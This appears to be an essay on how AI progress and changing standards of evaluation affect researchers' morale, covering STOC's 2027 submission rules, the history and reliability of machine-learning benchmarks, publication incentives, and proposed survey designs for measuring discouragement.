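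STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules because, according to its committee, AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five submissions, publishes submissions with the authors' names, and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Its instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

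The committee had a good reason for the change. A proof used to be strong evidence that its author understood the problem, much as playing chess well is a sign of general ability in a person. With AI, people can now produce proofs they don't understand, so a committee that wants speakers who can answer questions has to check their understanding separately. The committee also published the rules before the deadline, though they will still disappoint people who are better at proving theorems than at explaining them.

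STOC's stated reasons for the rules are the number of submissions, their quality and the usefulness of the talks, so the rules are little evidence about morale. The rise in submissions could itself affect morale. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665. If the conference accepted 200 papers each time, the acceptance rate would fall from 25% to 12%, and many more authors would face rejection even if reviewers kept the same standard.

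*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) argues that conferences should rethink their role because works done almost entirely by AI increasingly match the papers they publish. In machine learning, Narayanan (2026) gave a conference keynote in July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, to address "great anxiety in the AI community". Narayanan argued that jobs will change radically, but that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

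### The case for fixed tests

Competitive tests can also raise morale, because they give credit to people their colleagues would otherwise ignore. Neural networks were unfashionable in the 2000s, but in 2012 one called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson note that its design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around such methods and says that people changed their minds only after seeing striking results on a test everyone understood. Because the test was fixed beforehand, doubters could not easily ask for a different one after the result.

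The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the complaints about them, including that they narrow research and reward gaming. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions locked away, but they put them on the internet and competed on them for years. Hardt argues that benchmarks still worked because their rankings of models are much more reliable than their scores. For example, three models might score 90%, 85% and 80% on one set of images and 70%, 62% and 55% on another, but rank in the same order on both. When researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different and messier data set, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

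That is a good argument that the right methods got credit under benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that benchmarks caused the progress. Larger data sets and faster processors arrived in the same years, and there was no similar field without benchmarks to compare it with.

Hardt also thinks the ranking has become less reliable, since some language models may have trained on more material close to the test than others. Benchmarks that combine many tasks have another weakness, because new entrants can change the order of the models already ranked. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and ranks models by adding up their places, with the lowest total winning. Model A comes first, first and second, for a total of 4, while model B comes second, second and first, for a total of 5. Two weak models then enter. They come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, which pushes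 A down to fourth place on that task. A's total rises to 6 and B takes the lead with 5, though neither model has changed. A's developers would lose their credit even though nobody had decided to move a standard.

A clear next goal can motivate people, and research on level of aspiration found that they usually aim higher after succeeding. The language researchers had mixed feelings about pursuing one goal after another. After Google's model BERT broke many records in 2018, researchers rushed to write papers about it and build harder benchmarks. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, saw that larger models would keep beating whatever test people made, and did not find that "inherently interesting". Rogers considered making another benchmark for GPT-3 but decided it would amount to testing a company's product for free.

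Fixed tests also encourage cautious choices. Koch and Peterson argue that when a field judges the significance of work by whether it gets a top score, the safest career move is to make small improvements to the current best system. Suppose a researcher can try a small improvement with an 80% chance of success or a new method with a 10% chance, and that the new method would be worth 20 times as much to the field. The new method has the higher expected value to the field (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.8), but if each success leads to one paper, a researcher who tries small improvements will publish eight times as many papers on average. In Koch and Peterson's analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018, work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated.

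*Position* (2026) proposes that the field value ideas above small leaderboard gains, partly because random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains researchers report. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing top scores could lead to exaggerated claims, unrealistic expectations and another AI winter. The expert-systems crash makes this a reasonable worry, but it came when the field had few agreed tests and companies could promise whatever they liked.

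Loosening a standard can also discourage researchers. Darwiche welcomed the looser measures of success that made neural networks useful, but he reported in 2017 that the popularity of neural networks had led some to question further investment in reasoning and planning. Researchers in those areas could lose support even if their own work hadn't failed, because a rival method was good enough for the products companies wanted to sell.

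### How to tell what lowers morale

All this evidence about morale is personal testimony. Language researchers surveyed their field in the summer of 2022 about disputed opinions, such as whether larger models would solve every important problem. In December 2026 three theorists began a survey on how FOCS, the other leading conference in theoretical computer science, should change. Neither survey was designed to find out why people feel discouraged.

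A better survey would be repeated every few months with the same researchers, and would cover their motivation, job security, funding, access to computing, and how much credit they expect for their current work. Between surveys, machines would solve the problems some of them were working on. If this lowers morale, those researchers' morale should fall more than that of colleagues with similar jobs and budgets whose problems remain unsolved. If a moving standard lowers morale, it should fall when researchers come to expect less credit for a result they have already achieved, even though their pay and prospects stay the same.

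Comparing tenured professors with junior colleagues partly tests whether job insecurity explains the discouragement, because tenured professors can lose their research problem without losing their job. If both groups are about equally discouraged, job insecurity cannot be the main cause. Callison-Burch's crisis suggests that tenure doesn't fully protect morale, though Callison-Burch also said that tenure helps and that younger people had a harder time.

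Researchers could also study what happens when departments change their rules. Suppose some departments adopt a rule like Guo's while others keep their old criteria, and 80% of students in each group initially plan to stay in research. A year later, 60% plan to stay where the rule changed and 65% where it did not. AI's progress, the job market and other shared influences would account for the 15-point fall common to both groups, and the new rule would account for at most the other 5 points. Even those 5 points could have another cause if the departments that changed their rules were the ones where AI had already solved the most problems, so it would be best to choose at random which departments change first.
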